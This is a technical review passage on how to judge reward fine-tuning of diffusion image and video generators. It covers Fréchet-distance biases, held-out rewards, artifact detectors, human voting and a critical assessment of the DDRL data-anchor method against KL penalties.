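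A worse FID after reward fine-tuning may therefore mean that compositions have become simpler than COCO's, with no loss of detail. A very low FID doesn't guarantee realism either. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators to minimise the Fréchet distance directly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they reached an FID of 0.72, while real photographs held out from training score 1.68. Generators trained with newer feature networks looked better but had a worse FID. Yang and colleagues recommend dividing each network's distance by the value for held-out real photographs, so that real photographs score 1, and averaging over several networks. Their post-training reached 1.89 on this measure with six networks. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for training that lowers the distance in one feature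 space while other differences remain, and checks its results with feature networks that it did not train on.

### Real photographs or base-model samples

The choice of reference set for FID can determine which method scores better. Real photographs favour a denoising loss computed on similar photographs, while samples from the base model favour a KL penalty, which directly limits the distance from that model. Using base-model samples also means that even improvements worsen the score, because the base model matches itself perfectly.

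*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* calls this problem "reference mismatch". It generates 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compares them with the base model's images for the same prompts. To avoid penalising wanted changes, it proposes a spectral distance that compares only the spread of the two sets. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of a covariance matrix are the variances along its main axes, and the distance is $\sum_i(\lambda_i^{\text{base}}-\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}})^2$. In the one-feature example, it separates the two changes that FID confuses:

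| Change in the generated images | Fréchet distance | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by half a standard deviation | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard deviation halves | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The spectral distance does not depend on what varies between images. If varied noise patterns replaced varied backgrounds and produced the same spread, the distance would stay at zero. The sample is also small, since 40 prompts with 50 images each give 2,000 images for 2,048 features. Yang and colleagues point out that a reliable covariance estimate needs far more images than features.

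All these distances usually pool images from many prompts, so they can miss a model that draws nearly the same picture every time it receives a given prompt, because its output still varies from prompt to prompt. A direct test generates several images from the same prompt, changing the random seed that sets the starting noise, and averages the feature distance between them. Sorokin and colleagues reported a measure of this kind, DINO diversity, for ImageReFL.

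Diversity across seeds can also rise because images have random defects or ignore the prompt. A model that draws "two green dogs" correctly half the time will show more variety than one that always gets the number and colour right. Measuring diversity only among images that match the prompt would remove this advantage.

### Video: frames count more than motion

FVD applies the same formula to features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in short clips. It can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, so its features need not describe movement. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) tested this by distorting real videos in two ways. One set had the same distortion in every frame of a clip, while the other had a new distortion of equal strength in each frame, which made the clip flicker. FID on individual frames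 was almost identical for the two sets. The flicker raised FVD by 17% on videos of human actions but by less than 4% on videos of faces.

Ge and colleagues also froze generated videos and selected a subset whose features matched those of the real videos. FVD fell sharply, which shows that videos with no motion can still get a good FVD. In one experiment with a data anchor, the output with the best FVD was nearly static.

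Features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned by filling in missing parts of unlabelled videos, respond more strongly to flicker than I3D features do. Lee and Kim measured how much of the flickering clips' distance from real video lay along the ten main directions associated with blurred frames and the ten associated with flicker. With I3D, 66% of the distance lay along the blur directions and 27% along the flicker directions, compared with 18% and 61% with VideoMAE-v2. The two groups of directions overlap, so these shares are not separate parts of the total, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on the feature network.

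### Reward models not used in training

A higher score on a reward model not used in training, as in ReFL's run with HPS, is evidence of real improvement only if that model doesn't share the training reward's flaws. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP score all rise as classifier-free guidance increases, even when the images become oversaturated and develop artifacts. For SDXL's pictures of an astronaut riding a horse, HPS v2 rose from 31.45 to 32.60 as the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20. PickScore and an aesthetic score did not rise steadily with guidance.

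*Guidance Matters* corrects for the bias by calculating how much ordinary guidance each new sampling method is equivalent to. At every step, it takes the difference between the method's noise prediction and the prediction without a caption, and splits it into a part that ordinary guidance could produce and a perpendicular remainder. The size of the first part gives an equivalent guidance scale, and the method is then compared with ordinary guidance at that scale. Most of the eight methods tested won far less often in this comparison. A similar test of reward fine-tuning could include the base model at stronger guidance as an extra baseline.

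Reward models also tend to share a bias toward attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 attributes of 100 faces one at a time and scored the results with reward models. Attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute for PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPS v3 (coefficients from 0.49 to 0.68). For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. A generator that made every face more attractive could therefore score higher on its training reward and on most held-out rewards while its faces became more alike.

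If a held-out reward falls while the training reward rises, that is strong evidence of reward hacking. A rise in both doesn't rule out damage to detail and realism, because it can come from a bias the two rewards share.

### Artifact detectors

Hong and colleagues used pairs of clean and defective images to show that preference models often miss warped objects and extra limbs. They built a detector for such faults, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labelled samples. It uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, prompted with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search found a good wording for the question, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, with two ties, for an accuracy of 80%.

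A detector with 80% accuracy is useful for comparing thousands of images, but it misjudges about one image in five, and it may miss defects more often when they differ from those in the small labelled set. It also can't measure missing content or lack of variety. A plain object on a white background may contain no artifact even if the prompt called for a busy street, and a hundred near-copies of a clean image would all pass.

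Hong and colleagues then added the detector's score to the training reward. With HPS as the other reward, realism on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Because the model was trained on the detector's score, that score was no longer an independent check, so they needed the separate benchmark to show that the images had improved.

### Blind human votes

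In a blind vote, people see images from two models in random order, without labels, and choose the better one. They can notice faults that no detector was built to find. But people have biases, and reward models trained on human choices learn the same ones.

Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image fidelity. The effect was stronger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference. In simulated leaderboards built from these rankings, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, while more attractive real faces led by only about 12 points. It would therefore be better to have people judge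 detail, realism and agreement with the prompt separately, though careful wording reduces the bias without removing it.

To judge variety, voters need to see several images from each model for the same prompt, as in Sorokin and colleagues' study.

The number of voters matters as well as the number of votes. In the DDRL study, Ye, Zheng and colleagues collected about 9,600 video comparisons from 15 people, half of whom had co-written the paper. The voting was double-blind, but someone who has watched many videos from a method may recognise its style. Votes from one person also reflect that person's tastes, so 9,600 votes from 15 people are weaker evidence than the same number from hundreds. Mannering and colleagues dealt with this by averaging each participant's answers before testing for an effect.

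### The denoising loss as an alarm

The denoising loss on real images takes much less work to measure than human preference, because it requires no finished samples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues report that when a checkpoint's loss has risen by more than 10%, its outputs mostly show reward hacking. They offer this as a possible warning sign and acknowledge that they have no reliable automatic detector. They do not report how often the sign misses hacking or gives a false alarm.

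A 10% rise in the loss can be large because most of the loss may be irreducible error, which even a perfect denoiser would make. Two of the trained video models had losses of 0.119 and 0.121. If 0.11 of a loss of 0.12 is irreducible, a 10% rise in the total, to 0.132, more than doubles the reducible error, from 0.01 to 0.022. If only 0.06 were irreducible, the same rise would increase the reducible error by 20%. The split for these models is unknown and varies with the images and noise levels, so the 10% threshold may not apply to another generator.

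The loss averages over the whole image and many noise levels, so small visible defects can leave it almost unchanged. Suppose the reducible error triples, from 0.01 to 0.03, in 2% of the image. The average rises by 0.0004, or 0.3% of a total loss of 0.12. If the damage is a fine texture that matters only at a tenth of the noise levels, the rise is about 0.03%. Monitoring the loss, like training with a data anchor, can also miss defects unlike anything in the real images.

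A lower denoising loss doesn't always mean better images. Xu, Luo and colleagues compared several diffusion models on small photographs. Models with less reducible error near the noise level where the irreducible error starts to rise had a worse FID, while those with less reducible error at somewhat lower noise had a better FID. Averaging the loss over all noise levels mixes the two effects. A more informative check would report the loss separately at each noise level and use the same images and random noise for every checkpoint, so that much of the random variation cancels.

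Ye, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a steep rise in reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation are also signs of hacking. In one of their own cases, however, the standard deviation rose. Training the smaller base model with DanceGRPO, a rival method they regard as prone to hacking, raised the standard deviation of its VideoAlign reward for text-to-video from 0.52 to 0.68.

When a model is trained with the denoising loss as a data anchor, a low loss mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Measuring the loss on held-out images would reveal memorisation, but the model would still have been trained to do well on this measure. The loss remains an independent check on a model trained with a KL penalty. That penalty directly limits divergence from the reference model, which makes the divergence a less reliable measure of quality. Ye, Zheng and colleagues saw noise textures appear in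 such a model while its KL divergence stayed stable.

### What a fair comparison requires

A strong enough anchor or penalty preserves quality by preventing the model from learning the reward. Researchers therefore need to compare the image quality of different methods at the same reward. They can select checkpoints with equal rewards or, better, plot quality against reward for several penalty strengths. In their image experiments, Ye, Zheng and colleagues chose checkpoints with similar text-rendering accuracy, between 82% and 85%.

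Each method also needs the same tuning effort. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* tried KL weights from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. SDXL gave good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. A weight copied from another paper can therefore make a KL penalty look useless. Ye, Zheng and colleagues spent over 15% of their computation choosing settings for the rival methods. Repeating runs with different random seeds would show whether a difference between methods exceeds the difference between two runs of the same method.

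The compared models should also have access to the same images. If only the anchored model trains on a set of excellent photographs, its advantage may come from the photographs. A fair baseline would start from a model already fine-tuned on the same set and use that model as the reference for its KL penalty. The DDRL video experiments partly met this condition, because the base model had already trained on the dataset used for the anchor. But that dataset came from the same distribution as the test set, so the anchor kept training the model on material that closely matched the test.

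The deciding measure should be one that neither method optimises. This rules out distance from the base model, which the KL penalty optimises, and the denoising loss, which the anchor optimises. Separate votes on realism and variety would work if the voters were not involved in the research and saw several images per prompt. A Fréchet distance could support the votes if it used several feature networks and real photographs from a source unrelated to the anchor set.

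## DDRL: the loss inside reinforcement learning, tested against KL penalties

Ye, Zheng and colleagues ran the largest test of a data anchor against a KL penalty in their study of DDRL (Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning), which used about a million GPU-hours. *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2024, had already used a pretraining loss in reinforcement learning over millions of images, with rewards for human preference, composition and social diversity. The DDRL study adds a theorem about the distribution the combined objective leads to, and a direct comparison with training under a KL penalty.

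### One training iteration

DDRL needs a dataset of captioned videos or images, a reward model and the network it is training. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a prompt $c$ and a real video $\tilde x_0$ that belongs to it.
2. The current model generates a group of $N$ rollouts for the same prompt. It uses a random sampler, so every denoising step has a known probability.
3. The reward model scores the rollouts, and the algorithm computes each one's advantage, $A^n=(r^n-\text{mean})/(\beta\cdot\text{std})$, from the group's mean and standard deviation.
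4. At each noise level chosen for training, the algorithm adds fresh noise $\epsilon^n$ to the real video, once per rollout, and computes
$$L_t^n=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t^n,t,c)-\epsilon^n\big\|^2-A^n\log p_\theta(x_t^n\,|\,x_{t+1}^n,c)$$
5. It adds up the gradients over all rollouts and noise levels and updates the weights once.

The first term is the denoising loss on the real video, marked by the tilde. In the second term, $x_{t+1}^n$ and $x_t^n$ are neighbouring states of a rollout, and $p_\theta$ is the probability of the step from one to the other. The sampler computes a mean from the network's prediction and adds random noise, so $-\log p_\theta$ is the squared distance between that mean and the state the sampler reached, divided by twice the variance of the step, plus a constant.

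Suppose the mean for one number in the latent is 0.50 and noise makes the sampled value 0.54. The update moves the mean up towards 0.54 if the finished video scores above its group's average, and down if it scores below. Most of these changes are unrelated to the reward and cancel over many rollouts.

ReFL computes its denoising and reward losses on unrelated prompts, and ImageReFL computes both on the same noisy photograph. DDRL uses the same prompt for both terms but different inputs. It computes the denoising loss on a noised real video and the reward term on the model's own partly denoised videos. The denoising loss therefore regularizes the model on the same kind of prompt that the reward is training it on.

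### Memory and computation

A KL penalty needs a prediction from the frozen reference model at every trained step of every rollout. In DDRL, the target is the noise the program just added to the video, so no second network has to supply it. According to the project summary from NVIDIA, where part of the team worked, the reference model serves only as a sampler, and real data or images generated in advance can replace it.

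Dropping the reference model saves 28 gigabytes of memory for a model with 14 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, though a large training run spreads that memory over many processors. The saving is small in LoRA training, because switching off the added matrices recovers the reference model without a second copy.

The anchor does cost computation, because the network has to process the noised real videos as well as the rollouts. Ye, Zheng and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper version that picks one random noise level per rollout for the denoising loss instead of computing it at every trained step. The table shows the work per prompt for eight rollouts and ten trained steps. The last column assumes the usual rule of thumb that backpropagation costs about twice as much as the prediction itself:

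| Regularisation | Predictions with backpropagation | Predictions without | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 240 |
| KL penalty | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| DDRL, loss at every trained step | 160 | 0 | 480 |
| DDRL, loss once per rollout | 88 | 0 | 264 |

By this estimate, the full version takes more compute than a KL penalty, because the penalty needs no gradients for the reference model's predictions. The lighter version takes about 10% more compute than training without regularisation. These figures exclude the compute for generating and scoring rollouts, which every method has to do.

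### The Cosmos2.5 video experiments

Ye, Zheng and colleagues used two versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's generator of physically plausible video, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained each version separately on each of two rewards. One reward was the average of three VideoAlign scores, in which a vision-language model rates text alignment, visual quality and motion quality. The other was the average of five VBench scores: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, and the aesthetic and technical quality of the frames. All prompts contained text, and half also included a starting image.

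DDRL had two rivals. Flow-GRPO used a KL penalty. DanceGRPO had no explicit penalty and relied on starting all of a prompt's rollouts from the same initial noise. The main runs lasted 128 iterations with 16 prompts each, which means 128 weight updates and about 2,000 prompts. Average rewards on 1,044 test prompts were:

| Reward | Model and task | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
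| VideoAlign | 2B, text to video | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 |
| | 2B, image to video | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 |
| | 14B, text to video | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 |
| | 14B, image to video | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| VBench | 2B, text to video | 0.830 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| | 2B, image to video | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| | 14B, text to video | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.835 |
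| | 14B, image to video | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.819 |

(The paper prints 4.050 for the base model in the sixth row, evidently the sum of the five scores. Dividing by five gives 0.810.)

DDRL raised the reward in all eight rows. In blind votes, people preferred its videos to those of the base model and both rivals in every setting. VBench is less informative than VideoAlign here because every model scored 0.99 on motion smoothness, and a video with little movement can score well on consistency.

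Voters did not compare the methods at equal reward. On the 2B model, Flow-GRPO's average VideoAlign score did not rise, so voters were comparing a model that had learned from the reward with one that had learned almost nothing. DDRL could have won without preserving quality any better. The closest match in reward was image-to-video on the 14B model, with VideoAlign scores of 0.134 and 0.128. DDRL won there too, but its advantage was generally smaller on the 14B model. Ye, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the lower learning rate they used at that size to limit reward hacking in the competing methods, and they expect the gap to widen with more training.

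DanceGRPO is the clearer case of reward hacking. It had the highest VideoAlign average in three of the four rows, yet voters preferred DDRL. Its visual and motion scores rose while text alignment fell in all four rows, from 1.69 to 1.50 and from 1.57 to 1.46 on the 2B model, and from 1.58 to 1.47 and from 1.46 to 1.38 on the 14B model. The paper describes the 2B declines as 16% and 28%, but these averages give 11% and 7%. Some of the videos were over-coloured and stylised in ways that ignored the prompt. The problem is partly due to the reward, because averaging three scores allows gains in two to offset a loss in the third.

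DDRL raised all three VideoAlign scores in every row. Ye, Zheng and colleagues call it the only method to do so, which is true for the 2B model. On the 14B model, Flow-GRPO also raised all three scores for both tasks, and its text alignment score in image-to-video was slightly higher than DDRL's, at 1.55 against 1.51.

### Noise textures under a stable KL divergence

Flow-GRPO's weak results do not appear to come from a badly tuned KL penalty. Ye, Zheng and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that all of them led to severe reward hacking after 256 iterations. For the main runs they chose 0.01, the value they attribute to the original Flow-GRPO paper, because it reduced the worst artifacts. They acknowledge that it also held back legitimate gains in reward.

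Ye, Zheng and colleagues' most direct evidence against the KL penalty is a run at $\beta=0.1$. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through training and stayed stable, but videos from a later checkpoint had unrealistic noise textures. They take this as support for their argument that the reference model is unreliable on unfamiliar half-finished videos.

The run shows that a flat KL curve does not guarantee clean video, but the cause is less clear. A constant divergence fixes only the average distance from the reference model, and the model can keep changing at that distance. The sampler may also have contributed. Flow-GRPO's rollouts used only ten random steps, against 20 for DDRL, and a coarse random sampler can leave noise in its output. If the training rollouts already contained some noise, the reward could have done little to train the generator to avoid it. A Flow-GRPO run with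 20 steps would have tested this.

### Longer training and the cheaper loss

Doubling DDRL's training to 256 iterations had little effect on the 2B model's VideoAlign reward:

| Version | Iterations | Text to video | Image to video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.408 | 0.079 |
| DDRL, loss at every trained step | 128 | 0.604 | 0.177 |
| DDRL, loss at every trained step | 256 | 0.627 | 0.180 |
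| DDRL, loss once per rollout | 256 | 0.636 | 0.143 |

In further votes, people showed no loss of preference for DDRL's videos after the longer training. By contrast, after 256 iterations they preferred the base model's videos to those of both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Because all three methods ran for the same number of iterations, this is the best evidence in the video study that DDRL delays hacking. But the second half of DDRL's run added only 0.023 and 0.003 to the reward, and a model that has nearly stopped changing has little opportunity to start hacking. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with an anchor weak enough for DDRL's reward to rise as far as DanceGRPO's.

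Ye, Zheng and colleagues describe the lower-compute loss as equally effective. The text-to-video score is consistent with that, but on image-to-video its gain over the base model was 0.064 instead of 0.101, more than a third smaller. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Differences besides the regulariser

All the methods started from the same base model, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues put real effort into tuning the rivals. But they implemented each rival from its own paper and code, and the set-ups differed in several ways:

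| Setting | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling steps per rollout | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Steps used for training | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Explicit regularisation | none | KL penalty on rollouts | denoising loss on real videos |
| $\beta$ in the main runs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The samplers and the use of guidance also differed, and using the same $\beta$ for Flow-GRPO and DDRL doesn't constrain them equally. Running DDRL without the denoising loss, with everything else unchanged, would measure the loss's effect directly. DanceGRPO comes closest to such a run, but it also shares the initial noise within a group and trains on two more steps.

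Only DDRL trained on real videos during reinforcement learning, and these videos closely resembled the test set. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO used only the prompts from the same dataset, plus starting images where the task needed them.

The most important missing baseline is the reference-model penalty computed on noised real videos. DDRL changes both the inputs and the targets, but its argument against KL penalties concerns only the inputs. If this baseline performed as well as DDRL, developers could keep a KL-type penalty and just compute it on noised real videos.

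The voting panel was small, and about half its members were authors of the paper. The main video experiments had 24 pairings (two sizes, two rewards, two tasks and three opponents), so the roughly 9,600 comparisons average about 400 per pairing. If DDRL won 40% of 400 comparisons and lost 18%, its lead would be 22 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if every vote were independent. The actual margin would be larger because each person voted many times. Voters also saw only one video from each model at a time, so they could not have noticed a loss of variety across seeds.

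### Images anchored to the base model's own samples

In an experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Ye, Zheng and colleagues removed the advantage of real data by using images generated by the base model before training for the denoising loss. The text-rendering reward depended on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the text in an image into the requested text. They trained only a LoRA adapter for around 300 iterations, with 24 rollouts per prompt.

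They then picked checkpoints with similar text-rendering scores. The last column gives DDRL's lead in blind votes, in percentage points:

| Method | Text rendering | CLIP score | PickScore | ImageReward | DDRL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | not given |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
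| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | – |

DDRL kept all three held-out scores at about the base model's level. The other methods tended to produce simplified or cartoonish pictures dominated by large, centred lettering, which is easy for the software to read. DDRL kept more of the original backgrounds and realism. Its anchor images contained plenty of background detail, but they often misspelled the requested text, so the denoising loss must have worked partly against the reward.

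This comparison is fairer than the video one because the rewards are close and the base model could already make everything in the anchor images. DDRL's slightly lower text score explains little of the difference in ImageReward. DDRL achieved 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain in text score. If Flow-GRPO's drop in ImageReward had grown in proportion to that gain, stopping at DDRL's text score would have reduced the drop only from 0.10 to about 0.09.

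Two other differences could explain some of DDRL's better quality. Ye, Zheng and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 because they found this more stable for DDRL. If Flow-GRPO kept the higher rate, the gain could come partly from slower training. The anchor images were sampled with guidance, at a scale of 4.5. Training on them pushes the network's unguided prediction toward guided images, whereas a KL penalty against the unguided reference prediction does not. Testing a KL penalty against the guided prediction would have shown whether this matters.

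All three held-out scores rate one image at a time, so the experiment gives good evidence for realism but little evidence about diversity, though Ye, Zheng and colleagues also read the scores as evidence that DDRL preserves diversity.

### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained generator on a curated dataset before reinforcement learning. Because DDRL includes the supervised loss, Ye, Zheng and colleagues tried skipping that stage. In one run, they fine-tuned the pretrained Cosmos model for 20,000 iterations on 512 GPUs and then applied DDRL. In the other, they applied DDRL directly to the pretrained model, using the same curated videos for the supervised loss.

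The direct and two-stage runs had similar VideoAlign rewards, and their denoising losses were 0.119 and 0.121, respectively. DDRL needed far less curated data, since none of the video runs used more than 8,000 distinct examples. The overall saving in computation is smaller than it might seem, because reinforcement learning used most of the compute in both runs.

DDRL optimises these same two measures. Curated fine-tuning is also meant to improve framing, lighting and realism, which a reward model may miss and which barely affect an average denoising loss. The paper reports no human votes for this test. The two-stage run was also simpler than the procedure behind the main experiments, in which the developers fine-tuned separate models on six categories of video and merged them.

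The test also doesn't show whether the anchor made the shortcut possible, since Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO might reach a similar reward starting from the pretrained model.

### Adoption and independent tests

Ye, Zheng and colleagues say that the public Cosmos2.5 models received their final training with DDRL. The models' technical report, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), found higher VideoAlign rewards and better results in human voting after reinforcement learning. This before-and-after comparison suggests that the whole procedure is useful, but it does not show that a KL penalty would have done worse.

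The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* says DDRL has been validated at industrial scale and concludes that data regularisation is critical for preventing reward hacking in large-scale training. It adds no experiments and relies on the GPU-hours and votes reported in the original paper. The GPU-hours show that DDRL runs at scale, but they don't make up for a missing baseline. *SHIFT*, by Ye, Yang and colleagues, extends the idea to motion by combining a loss on real clips with weighted rollouts, but it isn't a replication either.

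A more independent test comes from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, who compared DDRL's data anchor with KL penalties on the image generator Z-Image. They did not rerun the original algorithm. Instead, they put the anchor inside DiffusionNFT, one of the newer methods that compute the flow-matching loss on noised rollouts. With $v$ as the true velocity and $r$ as an advantage rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its loss is

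$$r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2,\qquad v^\pm=v_{\text{old}}\pm b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of an earlier copy of the model, and $b$ is a constant. When $r=1$, the network learns to reproduce the rollout. When $r=0$, the loss pulls the mirror-image prediction $v^-$ towards the rollout, which pushes the network away from the rollout.

Zheng and colleagues trained with four rewards: GenEval, which checks objects, counts and colours; PickScore; HPS v2.1; and a mixture of PickScore, HPS and CLIP score. The default KL weight was 0.0001 and the larger one 0.01. They measured quality with DeQA and MANIQA, both learned ratings of single images, and agreement with long prompts with DPG:

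| Training reward | Regularisation | Reward | DeQA | MANIQA | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Default KL | 0.938 | 3.24 | 0.39 | 79.8 |
| | Larger KL | 0.952 | 3.17 | 0.35 | 83.3 |
| | Data anchor | 0.923 | 3.64 | 0.50 | 81.8 |
| PickScore | Default KL | 0.842 | 3.71 | 0.39 | 82.8 |
| | Larger KL | 0.830 | 3.47 | 0.35 | 82.2 |
| | Data anchor | 0.814 | 3.77 | 0.51 | 82.8 |
| HPS v2.1 | Default KL | 0.377 | 4.05 | 0.45 | 80.4 |
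| | Larger KL | 0.350 | 3.38 | 0.35 | 82.8 |
| | Data anchor | 0.330 | 3.41 | 0.46 | 83.5 |
| Mixture | Default KL | 1.456 | 3.87 | 0.41 | 85.8 |
| | Larger KL | 1.407 | 3.51 | 0.38 | 85.7 |
| | Data anchor | 1.384 | 3.74 | 0.50 | 85.1 |

The data anchor gave the lowest reward of the three in every setting. Its gain over the base model without guidance was 98% of the default KL run's on GenEval, but only 70% to 78% on the other rewards. However, it had the best MANIQA score in every setting. Its DeQA score was higher than the default KL run's for GenEval and PickScore, but lower for the other two rewards, especially HPS.

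The anchor scored higher than the larger KL weight on both quality measures in all four settings, but its reward was 2% to 6% lower. These results partly support Ye, Zheng and colleagues, since raising the KL weight a hundredfold lowered DeQA every time instead of restoring quality.

However, the different targets of the two penalties are a simpler explanation for the result than the direction of the KL. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested without classifier-free guidance, and Z-Image performs poorly without it. The base model's DeQA is 3.02 unguided and 3.92 at a guidance scale of 5. The KL penalty pulled the network towards the unguided predictions, while the data anchor trained it on images from Qwen-Image-2, a separate generator. Whatever the type of penalty, strengthening it should lower quality if the target is weak and raise quality if the target is good images. Even so, every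 model with the data anchor had a lower DeQA than the guided base model.

The test has other weaknesses as an evaluation of DDRL. Zheng and colleagues were introducing a rival regulariser, which beat all the others on most quality measures. They report results at several regularisation strengths for their own method and the KL penalty, but only one set of results for the data anchor. A weaker anchor might have reduced the reward less. They also used automatic scores instead of human votes and didn't match the rewards.

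They also found that reinforcement learning with the default KL penalty harmed Z-Image and Qwen-Image more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model in DDRL's image experiment. Passaro and colleagues compared regularisers on the same Stable Diffusion model at matched reward, which most of these tests did not do, but their baselines do not include DDRL.

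## Choosing the images, the noise levels and the weight

Zheng and colleagues' comparison suggested that the images used for a data anchor can matter more than the formula. Developers also have to choose the noise levels at which they compute the denoising loss and its weight relative to the reward.

### What the images pull the model towards

An anchor pulls the generator towards the distribution of the images it is computed on. If these are a random sample of the pretraining data, a well-trained base model already fits them about as well as it can, so the anchor's average gradient starts close to zero and grows only as the reward moves the model away. Such an anchor mostly keeps the model near where it started, so the model can still make dull pictures.

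A curated set, by contrast, is one the base model does not yet fit, so the gradient pulls the model towards it from the first update, even if the reward is switched off. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it can change a model a great deal. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 13,000 images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger generator. With SFT alone, the score on UniGen-Bench, a test of prompt following, rose from 51.84 to 58.22, and the HPS v3 reward rose from 8.71 to 9.28. Similar gains in a run anchored to these images would therefore not be evidence that the anchor had prevented reward hacking. Ma, Li and colleagues also warn that the trained model copies any bias or harmful content in the images.

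ReFL lies between these two cases. It computes the denoising loss on web images selected for predicted attractiveness, so the loss also pulls the model mildly towards images with high aesthetic scores.

Developers can generate samples from the base model without outside data, for exactly the prompts used with the reward. These samples were enough to preserve quality in DDRL's image experiment, but the model can't learn to do anything new from them.

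Real data can also replace the reward model. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT's loss with a real clip as the good example and the model's own clip for the same prompt as the bad one. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but it penalises good generated clips along with poor ones. Ma, Li and colleagues raise the same objection to a method that always prefers the Gemini image. They trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell Gemini's images from the model's own, and used its score as the reward, so a generated image that looks like Gemini's can score well. Their policy-gradient version reached 64.75 on UniGen-Bench, against 62.83 for the method they criticise.

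### SHIFT and the loss of motion

An anchor can introduce its own fault, as the SHIFT experiments show. Ye, Yang and colleagues designed SHIFT for video models that animate a given first frame. After SFT on real video, these models tend to produce sharper clips with less movement.

SHIFT scores movement with two networks. The first checks whether the estimated motion of each pixel explains the change in brightness between neighbouring frames. The second follows randomly chosen points through the whole clip. Both learn to distinguish real clips from generated ones, and their raw outputs serve as rewards. The generator then minimises

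$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SHIFT}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tilde A\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-\tilde\epsilon\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\tilde x_t$ is a rollout with noise $\tilde\epsilon$ added, $x_t$ is a real clip with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\tilde A$ is the rollout's advantage. The second term is the data anchor. In the first term, a positive advantage trains the network to reproduce the rollout, and a negative one trains it to predict the rollout's noise badly. A squared error with a negative weight has no lower limit, so Ye, Yang and colleagues clip advantages to between −10 and 10 and multiply the first term by 0.01. Each rollout's weight therefore stays between −0.1 and 0.1, while each real clip has a weight of 1.

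They fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, on about 4,000 clips from the DAVIS video collection. The appearance and motion columns are averages of VBench scores, and the motion score is a separate measure of how much moves:

| Method | Appearance | Motion | Motion score | FVD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 395.9 | – |
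| SFT | 85.07 | 76.09 | 2.69 | 322.8 | 1× |
| Flow-GRPO | 83.61 | 86.67 | 4.44 | 396.6 | 19.35× |
| SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 4.40 | 396.5 | 2.46× |

SFT alone cut the motion score from 4.39 to 2.69, while FVD improved from 396 to 323. VBench's measure of dynamic content fell from 0.67 to 0.33. FVD responds weakly to motion, and the reference clips came from the same collection as the training clips, which also favours SFT. The same happened on Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter model, where SFT reduced the motion score from 2.96 to 1.94 and FVD from 285 to 151.

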